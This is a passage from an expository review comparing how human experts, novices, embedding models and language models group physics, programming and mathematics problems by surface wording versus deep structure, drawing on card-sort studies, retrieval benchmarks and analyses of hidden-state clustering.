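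To compare two people's trees, the researchers calculated

similarity = ln(chunks in common + 1) / ln(total chunks in both trees + 1)

and subtracted the result from 1 to get a distance. The average distance between two experts was 0.52, compared with 0.73 between two intermediates and 0.81 between two beginners. Beginners were slightly closer to the experts (0.79) than to each other. There are many surface features by which to group a list of words, and the beginners had no reason to settle on the same ones. The physics novices in Chi and colleagues' study agreed with each other much more, perhaps because a picture of a block on a ramp suggests an obvious group.

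The review *Learning and Teaching Programming* cites a similar idea from Rist, who expected programmers to become more alike as they gained expertise, partly because they would learn a standard set of schemas. But in a 1987 study, Vessey asked experts and novices to reproduce programs and found great variation in how programmers organized their knowledge. McKeithen and colleagues' experts may have agreed partly because of the task, since a programming language fixes which reserved words go together but leaves programmers many ways to write a routine.

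The beginners were just starting the course, and many couldn't have known what CASE and OF do together, so they had to group the words some other way. The results therefore don't show that beginners preferred surface features to structure. The technique may also reflect a plan for memorizing the words more than a permanent arrangement in memory. The researchers suggested that sorting the cards might make the words easier to learn, and everyone sorted them, so the recall orders partly reflect that earlier sort.

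A tree also can't show everything a person knows about how items are related. DO belongs with WHILE in one kind of ALGOL W loop and with FOR and STEP in another, but in any single recall it has at most two neighbours. Weiser found in the early 1980s that programmers who are debugging also mentally group lines from different parts of a program if those lines affect the same result.

McKeithen and colleagues describe their result as a correlation between expertise and a way of organizing concepts. They write that to show this organization makes people better programmers, one would have to follow the same people as their skill changes.

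### Grouping lines by program or by syntax

Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, removed one of these problems by testing novices who, like the experts, already knew the language and the concepts behind the programs. The five novices and five experts saw 16 lines of code one at a time, in random order, and recalled as many as they could. They did this nine times, with a new random order each time, and nobody told them that the lines belonged together.

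The lines came from three programs, one that sorted data and two that drew random samples. They also fell into five syntactic types, or kinds of statement in the language. The counts below come from the labels in Adelson's plots.

| | Header | Assignment | Conditional (IF) | Loop (FOR) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting program** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **First sampling program** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
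| **Second sampling program** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Lines in the same row help to do the same job, while lines in the same column have the same form, which a reader can usually recognize from a keyword or symbol. In this report's terms, the columns are surface groups and the rows are closer to deep structure. The two groupings hardly overlap. Of the 120 pairs of lines, 35 share a program and 19 share a syntactic type, but only 4 share both. The adjusted Rand index between the groupings is about −0.07, close to the 0 expected by chance. Researchers can therefore use the set, like the crossed physics problems, to tell which basis people use.

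In this short conference paper, Adelson writes that the novices recalled more lines than the experts, in larger chunks and with more consistent organization. This is probably a slip, because Adelson also writes that every expert recalled every line of all three programs.

Adelson used multidimensional scaling to map the lines of code, placing lines near each other if people recalled them close together. Lines of the same syntactic type were neighbours on the novices' map, whereas each program had its own region on the experts' map. Hierarchical clustering of the recalls, which merges small groups into larger ones, supported the same contrast.

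The experts recalled each program's lines in the order a computer would run them, although they had never seen them in that order. The lines within the novices' groups had no regular order. The experts' ordering is the strongest evidence in the experiment that they understood what the lines did. Lines from one program often mention the same variables, so matching names might be enough to group them, but it wouldn't put them in running order. The novices could see the same names and still grouped the lines by syntax.

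Détienne points out that running order can support another interpretation. Some researchers think programmers understand code mainly through its goals, such as "sort these numbers". Others think they start with control flow, which is the order in which the steps run. Adelson's experts seem to have used both, so the result doesn't settle which comes first. In 1987, Pennington found that experts studying a program worked out its control flow first, and then its functions if they had enough time and a suitable task.

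Each group had five people, so one unusual expert could noticeably change the result, and a map made from a group's combined recalls can hide differences between individuals. The novices may also have known less than their familiarity with the language suggests. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes a study of 30 students who had completed a short course in BASIC. The share of students who fully understood what a statement did ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on the statement. A novice who can recognize a FOR statement may not be able to follow what it does in a sorting program.

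### When novices beat experts

If experts store programs by purpose, they may have more trouble than novices with details that don't affect the purpose. Adelson tested this in a second experiment in the conference paper and in a 1984 study, *When Novices Surpass Experts*, which used the same approach.

In the 1981 experiment, novices and experts first saw a flow chart that described either what a program does or how it does it. Then they saw the program with a question about one or the other. For a sorting program, a "what" question might be which order the results are in, and a "how" question might be which two entries the program compares first. In half of the combinations, the chart described one and the question was about the other. Adelson expected people to recover quickly from this mismatch if the question called for their usual way of thinking about programs.

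When the chart didn't match the question, experts were faster on "what" questions and novices were faster on "how" questions. Their errors followed the same pattern, so the novices weren't just answering hastily. When the chart matched the question, both groups answered both kinds of question equally quickly. *Extended Online Appendix*, a table of studies from a systematic review of research on reading code, likewise summarizes the 1984 results as showing that experts formed abstract representations and novices formed concrete ones.

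The matched condition shows that experts could represent the details and novices could represent the purpose when prompted, so the groups differed in what they represented by default. This is a reason to doubt that expertise simply adds knowledge, which would imply that experts should do at least as well as novices on every question. It also means that a test with only concrete questions could make experts look worse than novices at understanding programs.

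### When conventions mislead experts

Experienced programmers know many standard pieces of code, which Soloway and colleagues call "plans" and treat as schemas for programming. A plan for counting, for example, includes a variable that starts at 0, a step that adds 1, and a loop that repeats the step.

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested whether programmers use such plans to understand code. They wrote two programs that average a list of numbers and stop when they read 99999, which isn't part of the list. They left out the line that sets the counter's starting value and asked programmers to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for.

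| Conventional program | Unconventional program |
|---|---|
| Start the sum at 0 | Start the sum at −99999 |
| (missing line) | (missing line) |
| Read a number | Read a number |
| If it isn't 99999, add it to the sum and add 1 to the count | Add it to the sum and add 1 to the count |
| Repeat until the number is 99999 | Repeat until the number is 99999 |
| Divide the sum by the count | Divide the sum by the count |

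The count should start at 0 in the conventional program and at −1 in the unconventional one. Suppose the input is 4, 6, 99999. The unconventional program starts the sum at −99999 and adds all three numbers, which gives the correct sum of 10. It also adds 1 to the count three times, so the count has to start at −1 to end at 2 and give the correct average of 5. If the count starts at 0, the program divides 10 by 3.

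Of the 47 programmers who saw the conventional program, 37 (79%) filled in the line correctly, compared with 3 of the 44 (7%) who saw the unconventional one. The paper's text reverses these results, but its table and statistical test are both consistent with them. The three who got the unconventional program right took 4.0 minutes on average, while the 41 who got it wrong took 2.4. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of lines, predicted that the unconventional program would be easier.

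The participants had completed at least two semesters of programming, far less than the 2,000 hours of McKeithen and colleagues' experts. Feitelson argues that researchers should classify people by ability because labels such as "student" and "professional" are poor substitutes for it. The label "expert" in these studies is a poor substitute too. The 1983 test also had no novices for comparison.

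The following year, Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* compared novices with more advanced programmers. According to Détienne, the advanced programmers did better overall, but their performance dropped more when a program broke the conventions. They also tended to give the conventional answer where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were filling in the line from a plan.

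The two averaging programs look alike but need different starting values. The programmers' mistake shows that a schema can describe real structure and still come to mind because of a surface feature. A sum and a count above a loop were enough to suggest the usual counter. As with the physics shortcuts, that guess is usually right, and the error comes from not checking it. The instructions probably made checking less likely, because the researchers asked for the most reasonable line without saying what the program should calculate.

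Researchers disagree about how deep these plans are. *Extended Online Appendix* lists a 1988 debugging study in which Gilmore and Green concluded that plans give experts a surface-level representation of a program and are specific to a programming language. If so, a programmer might recognize the standard counter in Pascal without recognizing it in another language. But in 1990 Robertson and Yu asked programmers to group programs that "work the same way" and found representations that didn't depend on the language.

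Programming experience alone may not be enough to make people use plans. Davies (1990) compared programmers with similar amounts of programming experience, some of whom also had experience designing programs. Those with design experience used hints about plans to find related bugs, and they recalled more of the plans in a program.

In a 1991 study, Wiedenbeck gave novice and advanced programmers code with "beacons", which are lines typical of a particular operation, such as swapping two values in a sort. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did and benefited more from them. When Wiedenbeck put a beacon into a program that did something else, it tended to mislead people about the program's purpose. Researchers can test code models by changing such cues in the same way, without using a memory task.

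## Do models put same-structure problems together when asked to sort or search?

The simplest way to compare a language model with Chi and colleagues' physicists is to give it a card sort. Kortemeyer did this with GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025 for *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*. He uploaded, all at once, 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams, one for each semester of introductory physics. The questions didn't come from a textbook, so the model had probably not seen them in that form during training.

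GPT-5 Thinking produced 18 groups. The largest, "Forces & Newton's laws", had eight questions, and "Energy / Work / Power" had five. Other groups covered momentum, fluids, electrostatics and optics. None was about springs, ramps or cars, and Kortemeyer concluded that the model had not sorted the questions as a novice would.

The grouping wasn't clearly expert-like either. The optics group covers polarization, lenses and total internal reflection, which call for different laws. For example, a student needs the angle between two polarizing filters to find how much light passes through them, but needs the focal length and the distance to the object to find where a lens forms an image. Another group combines the photoelectric effect with radioactive decay. The questions in each of these groups belong in the same part of a textbook, but a student couldn't solve one by copying the method of another.

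A program that only looked for words like "lens", "capacitor" and "buoyant" could probably produce many such groups without any physics. The exams didn't vary objects and principles independently, as Chi and colleagues' second study did, so the sort can't show whether the model groups by objects or by principles. No students or professors sorted the same questions, and many students might have produced a similar list. Kortemeyer reports a single sort, so it's unclear whether the model would make the same groups again, and newer models may sort differently.

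GPT-5 Thinking answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly, so it could find a method for most of them. The sort doesn't show whether it used those methods to group the questions.

### Crossing wording with meaning

Embedding models don't write text, so they can't produce expert-sounding labels. Developers train them to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so they should be the most likely of any models to judge similarity well.

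Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, built a small test that crosses wording with correctness, using statements about the Carnot engine. This ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of the heat it receives into work, where T_C and T_H are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. The test has five correct statements of this rule in different wordings, and three incorrect versions of each with nearly the same wording. One incorrect version uses Celsius temperatures, one inverts the ratio, and one gives the fraction of heat that the engine discards.

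For an engine running between 500 K and 300 K, the correct formula predicts that 40% of the heat becomes work, while the three errors give 88%, −67% and 60%. Because the errors change the result so much, a physics teacher would probably group the 20 statements by error, with the five correct ones together.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large grouped the statements by wording. Each correct statement ended up near its three incorrect versions, most clearly after Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer subtracted the average of all 20 embeddings to remove what the statements had in common. A grouping purely by wording would score about −0.22 on the adjusted Rand index against the grouping by error. They conclude that embeddings "behave like novices" in this respect, but the test is small and they judged the groups from plots of a single model's embeddings.

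They also studied 992 handwritten solutions to a thermodynamics exam, which GPT-5.4 had transcribed. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have slightly more similar scores, but the highest rank correlation among nine embedding methods was only 0.198, where 1 is perfect agreement. This result is weak evidence about structure because two students can lose the same number of points for different mistakes.

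### Searching for the same problem in other words

In a larger test, based on search, researchers give an embedding model a problem and check whether a reworded version comes up first. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, built such a test from olympiad problems, which are hard competition problems for school students. A language model rewrote each problem at three levels and wrote near-misses. The table paraphrases one of their examples.

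| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Original | Find every n for which adding 1 to any divisor of n gives a prime or another divisor of n |
| Light rewording | The same, with different letters |
| Medium rewording | The same, with "prime" replaced by "has exactly two divisors" and divisibility written in terms of remainders |
| Heavy rewording | A theatre manager arranges n seats in equal rows and considers making each row one seat longer |
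| Near-miss | Similar wording to the original, but the condition involves square divisors of n + 1 |

The collection held 117,088 problems, including the originals, all the rewordings and the near-misses. The usual scores are Hit@1, the percentage of searches in which the correct answer comes first, and Hit@10, the percentage in which it is among the first ten. Wen and colleagues call these Recall@1 and Recall@10. The table gives both scores for three of the seven models they tested, based on about 15,000 searches.

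| Embedding model | Light: Hit@1 / Hit@10 | Medium: Hit@1 / Hit@10 | Heavy: Hit@1 / Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 11.4% / 96.9% | 2.5% / 91.6% | 0.01% / 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.8% / 92.1% | 2.9% / 87.2% | 0.01% / 36.9% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.8% / 86.9% | 1.6% / 81.9% | 0% / 15.6% |

Google's model ranked even the heavily reworded version in the top ten (Hit@10) in more than half of searches, though it nearly always ranked something else first. Ten problems drawn at random would include the right one less than once in 10,000 searches.

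Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, ran 500 of these searches with Gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For light rewordings, the correct answer ranked first in 12.2% of searches with Gemini and 8.6% with Qwen. For heavy rewordings, the figure was 0% with both. They measured similarity in wording by combining shared words, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and length. In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, depending on the model and the rewording, the top-ranked problem was closer in wording to the original than the correct answer was.

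One of their examples asks for which positive integers n the inequality

√(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x

holds for every real x ≥ n. These were the top five results:

| Rank | Result | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same text with < changed to > | 0.860 |
| 2 | The sum changed to a product | 0.840 |
| 3 | Medium rewording of the original | 0.831 |
| 4 | Light rewording of the original (the answer that counts as correct) | 0.821 |
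| 5 | Square roots changed to cube roots | 0.816 |

The first result differs from the original by one character, which reverses the inequality and changes the solution. In the original, n can be 1 or 2. Since √a is at most (a + 1)/2, the left side is at most x − ½ when n = 2. For every larger n, x = n + 1 is a counterexample. In the reversed version, no n works, because x eventually exceeds the sum of any fixed number of these square roots.

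The third row shows a problem with the scoring. The medium rewording is the same problem as the original, but it counts as a miss because only the light rewording is in the answer key. When the researchers test heavy rewordings, they keep the same search results and change only the answer key, so the fall in Hit@1 from 12.2% to 0% doesn't mean that the model ranked a worse problem first.

Rashid and Kellis's counts of the misses allow a fairer score that accepts any rewording as correct. By that score, the first result was correct in 74 of the 500 searches (15%) with Gemini's embeddings and in 50 (10%) with Qwen's. One of the original's near-misses came first in 420 searches with Gemini's and 446 with Qwen's. Both models still do badly, but these scores describe their performance better than 0%. The lower Hit@10 for heavy rewordings does reflect a real difference, since the theatre-style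 versions often fall out of the top ten.

### Searching for the same household task

Rashid and Kellis repeated the test on records from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Each record, or trajectory, contains an instruction and the steps an AI agent took to carry it out. The tasks come in six types, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. The researchers used 118 instructions to search 336 trajectories and counted a result as correct only if it had the same task type. Stricter versions also required a different object, or a different object and a different receptacle (the place where the object goes).

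| Requirement for a correct first result | Chance | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gemini-embedding-001 | MiniLM (a small, older model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task type | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same type, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

All three models scored below chance in the last row. Rashid and Kellis conclude that the models rely on the names of objects and receptacles instead of the structure of the task.

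The first row makes this conclusion less certain. When any object is allowed, the two stronger models find the right task type about 75% of the time. A search engine that ranked trajectories strictly by task type, and used the object only to break ties, could still score 0% on the stricter versions. Given "Place a remote control on the sofa", it would first return another trajectory about placing a remote control, which counts as wrong in those versions. Removing trajectories with the same object before the search would have avoided this problem.

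Qwen's below-chance score of 11.0% could also easily be luck, since it represents 13 correct results where chance would give about 17. Even the 75% may not reflect much understanding of structure, because words such as "heat" and "clean" often reveal the task type. When the researchers reordered the top ten results purely by similarity of wording, the models' scores improved on the household tasks, but the same change had slightly lowered their scores on lightly reworded mathematics problems.

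### Letting a language model choose

An embedding model processes each problem separately, while a language model that generates text can read several at once. Rashid and Kellis gave the top ten results of each mathematics search to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked each model to pick the problem with the same underlying technique and to ignore shared wording, variable names, numbers and stories.

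A model can't pick the right problem if it isn't among the ten, so the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each model achieved:

share of the gap closed = (Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) / (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before)

The results ranged from 5% to 63%, with the best coming from Claude Haiku 4.5 on light rewordings. With Gemini's embeddings, Haiku closed 58% of the gap, raising Hit@1 from 12.2% to about 62%. GLM-5.2 closed only 10% in the same test.

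On heavy rewordings, Claude's share dropped to 5% with Gemini's embeddings and 7% with Qwen's. The answer key is again a better explanation than a failure to recognize heavily reworded problems. Both tests used the same original problem and the same ten results, so a model that picks the light rewording gets credit only in the light-rewording test, although it has found the same problem in both. Claude probably made nearly the same choices both times, because the researchers had set the randomness of its output to zero. If so, its two Hit@1 scores can be added together, which means it picked an acceptable rewording in at least 65% of searches, compared with 15% for Gemini's embeddings alone.

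The key may also explain a result that surprised Rashid and Kellis. Asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to reason step by step roughly doubled its gains on light rewordings but cut its gains on heavy ones by a third to a half. The model may have picked the light rewording more often when it reasoned step by step.

Some of the improvement may come from memory. A model that has seen a famous problem in many forms might recognize it without working out its structure. Rashid and Kellis compared 57 problems from well-known competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the other 443. In one of six combinations of language model and embeddings, the gain was 19.8 percentage points larger for the famous problems. The other five also showed larger gains for the famous problems, by 1.4 to 8.1 points, but these differences were small enough to be chance. The one clear difference came from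 a Gemini model with Gemini embeddings. A Gemini model had also written the rewordings, so familiarity with its style may have contributed.

On the household tasks, the three language models closed 43% to 76% of the gap. In most of their remaining errors, they picked a trajectory of the right type that the answer key excluded because it involved the same object.

### Are the near-misses a fair test?

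These mathematics tests were arguably designed for embeddings to fail. They set rewordings of a problem against near-misses that keep its wording but change the mathematics, for example by reversing an inequality. Most real collections don't include such a near-miss for each problem. Rashid and Kellis report that when a wrong problem ranked first, it was nearly always closer in wording than the right one, but this is partly a result of how Wen and colleagues built the collection.

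Some near-misses may not differ in deep structure at all, if deep structure means the method of solution. The cube-root version of the inequality, which came fifth in the example, can be solved in the same two steps as the original. The bound ∛a ≤ (a + 2)/3 proves the inequality for n = 1, 2 and 3, and x = n + 1 is a counterexample for every larger n. Solving one version would therefore be very helpful to a student attempting the other. But the answer key accepts only an equivalent problem, so a language model that picked the cube-root version because it uses the same technique would have scored nothing, even though it had followed its instructions.

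The objection doesn't excuse the reversed inequality, and search tests need such conflicts for the same reason card sorts do. But the objection does mean the results don't describe ordinary searches. Two tests from June 2026 have no planted near-misses.

In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find problems with similar solutions. They selected 1,000 problems and matched each with 150 candidate problems that shared its topic, had a similar solution summary, or both. To make an answer key, they showed a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, a problem and two candidates, all with solutions, and asked which candidate's ideas and techniques were more similar to the problem's. Mestre and colleagues had used much the same format to test undergraduates. After 20 rounds of these comparisons, Georgiev's team calculated a relevance score for every candidate.

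The key's accuracy depends on the language model's judgment. Two of the researchers, who had experience with olympiad problems, made 200 of these comparisons, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them 78% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other on 75% of the 20 comparisons they both made. The model's agreement with the researchers is also some of the best evidence that a language model can group problems by method when asked, although the model could read the solutions, and the comparisons didn't systematically set similar wording against similar method.

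Georgiev and colleagues scored each ranking with nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant candidates are near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. With only problem statements as input, a method that counts shared words scored 0.448, text-embedding-3-large 0.540 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B 0.600. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family and the same size but has extra training on reasoning tasks, scored 0.685. Embeddings can therefore capture more than shared words, and how much they capture depends on training.

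The researchers also hid a reworded copy of each problem among 71,000 others. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B ranked the copy first 45% of the time, and Gemini-embedding-001 34%. The rewordings differ from those in MathNet, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the near-misses planted in MathNet account for much of the models' failure on it.

Embeddings also have trouble when the same idea is stated in the terms of different fields. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements, with each pair expressing the same idea in the terms of two branches of mathematics. One pair defines the identity map. In set theory, it is the function that sends each element to itself. In category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them, it is the map that leaves any other map unchanged when combined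 with it. The second definition is more general, but it gives the same map when the objects are sets.

The researchers checked whether each statement's partner was the closest of the other 539 statements. Across six existing models, this was true between 2.8% and 25.0% of the time. A plot of one model's embeddings shows statements clustering by field, with vector space vocabulary on one side and module theory vocabulary on the other. Even so, the best of the six models placed the partner among the ten closest statements 77% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

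Ye and colleagues then trained two of the models to match statements of the same mathematics, mostly pairing ordinary versions with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 17.0% to 27.2% and the best model's from 25.0% to 28.9%. Learning to match very different notations therefore seems to help a little with matching different vocabularies too.

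Someone who searches with a statement about vector spaces may well want more about vector spaces, so grouping by field isn't necessarily a mistake. But a search that groups by field would rarely show a mathematician that another field had already solved their problem, which is one of the uses Ye and colleagues have in mind.

### Does it help to ask models to ignore wording?

People can change how they sort when someone explains what counts as similar. Some embedding models also accept an instruction along with the search text. Georgiev and colleagues tested two instructions. One was to look for the same problem-solving structure even if the variables, symbols and phrasing were completely different, and the other was a general instruction to find the most relevant document. The table gives nDCG@10 for seven of the models, this time with solutions included in the candidates.

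| Model | How it compares problems | Default | General instruction | Instruction to ignore wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonReranker-Qwen3-32B | Reads them together | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.756 |
| Rank1-32B | Reads them together | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.674 |
| Diver-GroupRank-32B | Reads them together | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.675 |
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | Embeds them separately | 0.710 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
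| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embeds them separately | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.627 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | Embeds them separately | 0.616 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Embeds them separately | 0.557 | 0.545 | 0.539 |

The instruction to ignore wording changed the embedding models' scores by less than 0.02 in either direction. For three of the four models, the general instruction had about the same effect, so asking specifically to ignore wording made little difference. This isn't surprising, because the researchers added the instruction only to the search text, so the candidates' embeddings kept whatever emphasis on wording they already had.

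Models that read the problems together have more chance to follow the instruction. Rank1-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it judges a candidate, improved by 0.064 with the specific instruction and hardly at all with the general one. But Diver-GroupRank-32B, which also writes out its reasoning, got slightly worse. Rashid and Kellis always asked their language models to ignore wording, so their results don't show how much asking helped.

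### What does a failed search imply about a model that can reason?

Wen and colleagues contrast the models' poor search results with much better results on solving problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of 6,400 olympiad problems, and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. But different models did the searching, so the contrast doesn't show that a single model can solve a problem and still fail to recognize it when it is reworded.

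Georgiev and colleagues also ran an easier version of their search for reworded copies, with only the 150 candidates to choose from. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the copy first 26% of the time. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model of the same family and size that reads the two problems together, did so 85% of the time. The two models were trained differently, so reading the problems together may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows that a model can recognize reworded problems that a related embedding model misses.

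Embeddings are still useful because they require much less computation. To compare every pair among 60 exam questions, a language model would have to make 1,770 comparisons, and for 1,000 questions it would need almost 500,000. An embedding model processes each question once and turns it into a list of numbers, and a computer can then compare the lists very quickly. The drawback is that the model has to summarize each problem without any information about the later comparison. A reversed inequality sign is a tiny part of the text, so it can easily have little effect on the summary.

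A model can also solve problems well without a good search result. Rashid and Kellis gave DeepSeek-v4-flash 210 mathematics problems alone, with a problem that had similar wording but a different structure, and with an equivalent problem and its solution. It solved 67% to 70% in each condition, and most of its failures came from running out of space before it finished. On the problems it finished in all three conditions, it was right at least 97.6% of the time, so the equivalent problem could hardly improve its accuracy, and the similarly worded one rarely led it to a wrong answer.

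A related example has more room to help on harder problems. Wen and colleagues tested seven models on 35 olympiad problems, each of which experts had paired with a problem that uses a related idea. Human graders gave GPT-5 76.8% with no example, 75.2% with a problem and solution found by an embedding search, and 86.6% with the experts' choice and its solution. But Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the experts' choice than with no example, and with only 35 problems these differences could be due to chance.

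Embedding searches are good evidence about embedding models and any system that uses them to find related problems or group students' answers, but poor evidence about how GPT-5 or Claude recognizes a problem. Those models don't have to reduce a problem to one list of numbers before working on it. To learn whether their hidden states follow wording or structure, researchers need to take measurements inside a model that generates text.

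## When a model reads a problem, do its internal states reflect wording or structure?

A model's hidden states can cluster by wording even if they also contain each problem's structure. For example, a hypothetical model could represent each of the four spring and ramp problems with two numbers. The object number is 3 for a spring and −3 for a ramp. The principle number is 1 for conservation of energy and −1 for Newton's second law.

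| | Conservation of energy | Newton's second law |
|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| **Ramp** | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Both means are 0 here, so the object number has a variance of 9 and the principle number a variance of 1, and the object accounts for 90% of the total. Two problems with the same object but different principles have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while two with the same principle but different objects have (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8. Splitting the four problems into springs and ramps gives the two tightest clusters.

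A probe that checks whether the principle number is positive identifies the principle correctly every time. Hidden states can therefore cluster by surface features and still contain information about the deep structure.

A small difference can also matter in later computations. Suppose the next layer multiplies the principle number by 10 and leaves the object number alone. The states for the two energy problems become (3, 10) and (−3, 10), and their cosine similarity rises from −0.8 to 0.83. The states now cluster by principle, although the layer added no information.

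Real networks seem to give simple features more of the variance in their internal states. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) and *Representation biases* (2025) both discuss this tendency. Networks usually learn simpler features first, and the features they learn first tend to dominate. Methods that look for the largest differences, such as principal component analysis, can then miss other features that the network uses. The 2024 paper warns that sparse autoencoders may miss them too, because their training favors reproducing large differences. The objects in a problem are probably easier to detect than its principle, so a model's internal states would probably cluster by object even if the model works out both.

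### Clusters by format

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found very strong clustering by surface features in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*. They wrote the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats. Each circuit combines five or six inputs, each 0 or 1, through 12 to 16 gates such as AND and OR. The task is to work out how many outputs change if one input flips.

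The table shows how five of the formats describe one OR gate, G10. G10's inputs are IN_3 and the gate G7, which reverses IN_3. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on problems in each format.

| Format | The gate | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expression | `(IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3)` | 100% | 100% |
| Netlist (a hardware description) | `OR G10 (G10, IN_3, G7)` | 92.5% | 100% |
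| Graph | `IN_3 → G10, G7 → G10` | 90.0% | 100% |
| Compact notation | `[G10:O](IN_3,G7)` | 83.8% | 85.4% |
| Signal trace | `G10 ← OR(01) → 1` | 12.5% | 20.4% |

Yang and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens in each prompt. The averages formed 15 tight clusters, one per format. Format accounted for 96.8% of the variance, which left 3.2% for differences in logical content.

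They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares a problem's average distance to the rest of its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart. The average was 0.93, so a typical problem was roughly 14 times closer to other problems in its format than to those in the nearest other format. The spring and ramp problems scored 0.68 when grouped by object and −0.31 when grouped by principle, even though a probe could identify the principle perfectly.

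A model could have a format-independent notion of a logic circuit without placing equivalent problems close together, contrary to what Yang and colleagues say. In the four-vector example, if the object numbers were 5.5 and −5.5, the object would also account for 96.8% of the variance, but the probe would still make no mistakes. Neither measure tests whether a probe could identify the circuit from the remaining 3.2%.

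Every problem in the set calls for the same method, so the 3.2% also doesn't measure deep structure. If the model recognized each problem as a circuit simulation and represented that fact identically every time, the representation would add nothing to the variance. The 3.2% covers details that vary between circuits, such as the gates and their connections. To test for deep structure, researchers would need at least two kinds of problem that require different methods, each written in all 15 formats.

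The accuracy gap between formats is also less informative than it looks. Yang and colleagues describe the formats as equivalent, but their example of a signal trace shows only the values entering each gate, not where those values come from, so nobody could use it to work out what happens when an input flips. The compact notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR, although NAND and NOR gates can give different results for the same inputs. This ambiguity may be why GPT-5-chat scored only 85% on it, compared with 100% on the netlist and graph formats. Qwen's drop from 100% on Boolean expressions to 90% on graphs is better evidence that format matters, because both formats give the full wiring.

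### How averaging favours format

The clusters were present at layer 0, where the silhouette score was 0.94 and format accounted for 97.8% of the variance. At that layer, a token's list of numbers depends only on the token itself, so the average over a prompt depends only on which tokens it contains and how often. Prompts in different formats contain different symbols, and each prompt includes the name of its format at the start, so the prompts cluster by format before the model has processed anything.

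Both scores were at least 0.82 at all five layers that Yang and colleagues sampled, so the choice of the last layer can't explain the clustering. Averaging over tokens is a more likely cause, because most of a prompt consists of symbols and labels that every problem in its format shares. If two 1,000-token prompts have different hidden states at only 50 tokens, averaging shrinks the difference to at most a twentieth of its typical size at those tokens, and its contribution to the variance to at most 1/400. The last layer may also contribute, since the model uses it to predict the next token, which depends heavily on the format.

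In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) avoided averaging by using the hidden state at the last token. They compared ordinary language with simple arithmetic, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, and ended most of the texts with a question mark. At layer 0, a question mark has the same hidden state in every text, so it contains no information about what came before it. A linear classifier separated the two kinds of text perfectly at every layer except layer 0. The separation therefore came from the context, so averaging can't be the only reason why models separate kinds of text.

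The classifier couldn't have succeeded just by detecting digits or questions about numbers. The arithmetic included equations in digits, such as "3*1-2=?", and the same equations in words. The ordinary language included questions with numerical answers, such as what the atomic number of hydrogen is. But another classifier could perfectly distinguish equations in digits from equations in words, so the hidden states also contained information about the notation.

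Kisako and colleagues then tried word problems from GSM8K, a collection of elementary-school math questions, such as how many bolts of fabric a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The classifier always put the word problems on the language side, but they formed a cluster separate from both ordinary language and bare equations. The researchers suggest that the model has many arithmetic regions for different task formats instead of a single one.

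That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The classifier had to choose between language and arithmetic, and a word problem is mostly ordinary language. The hidden states for "2 + 1 = ?" and for the robe problem could share a small component for addition and still be far apart overall. One could check this by training a probe to distinguish addition from subtraction in equations, then testing it on word problems. Kisako and colleagues call for tests that change the hidden states to see whether the model's abilities change too.

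### Looking at changes instead of positions

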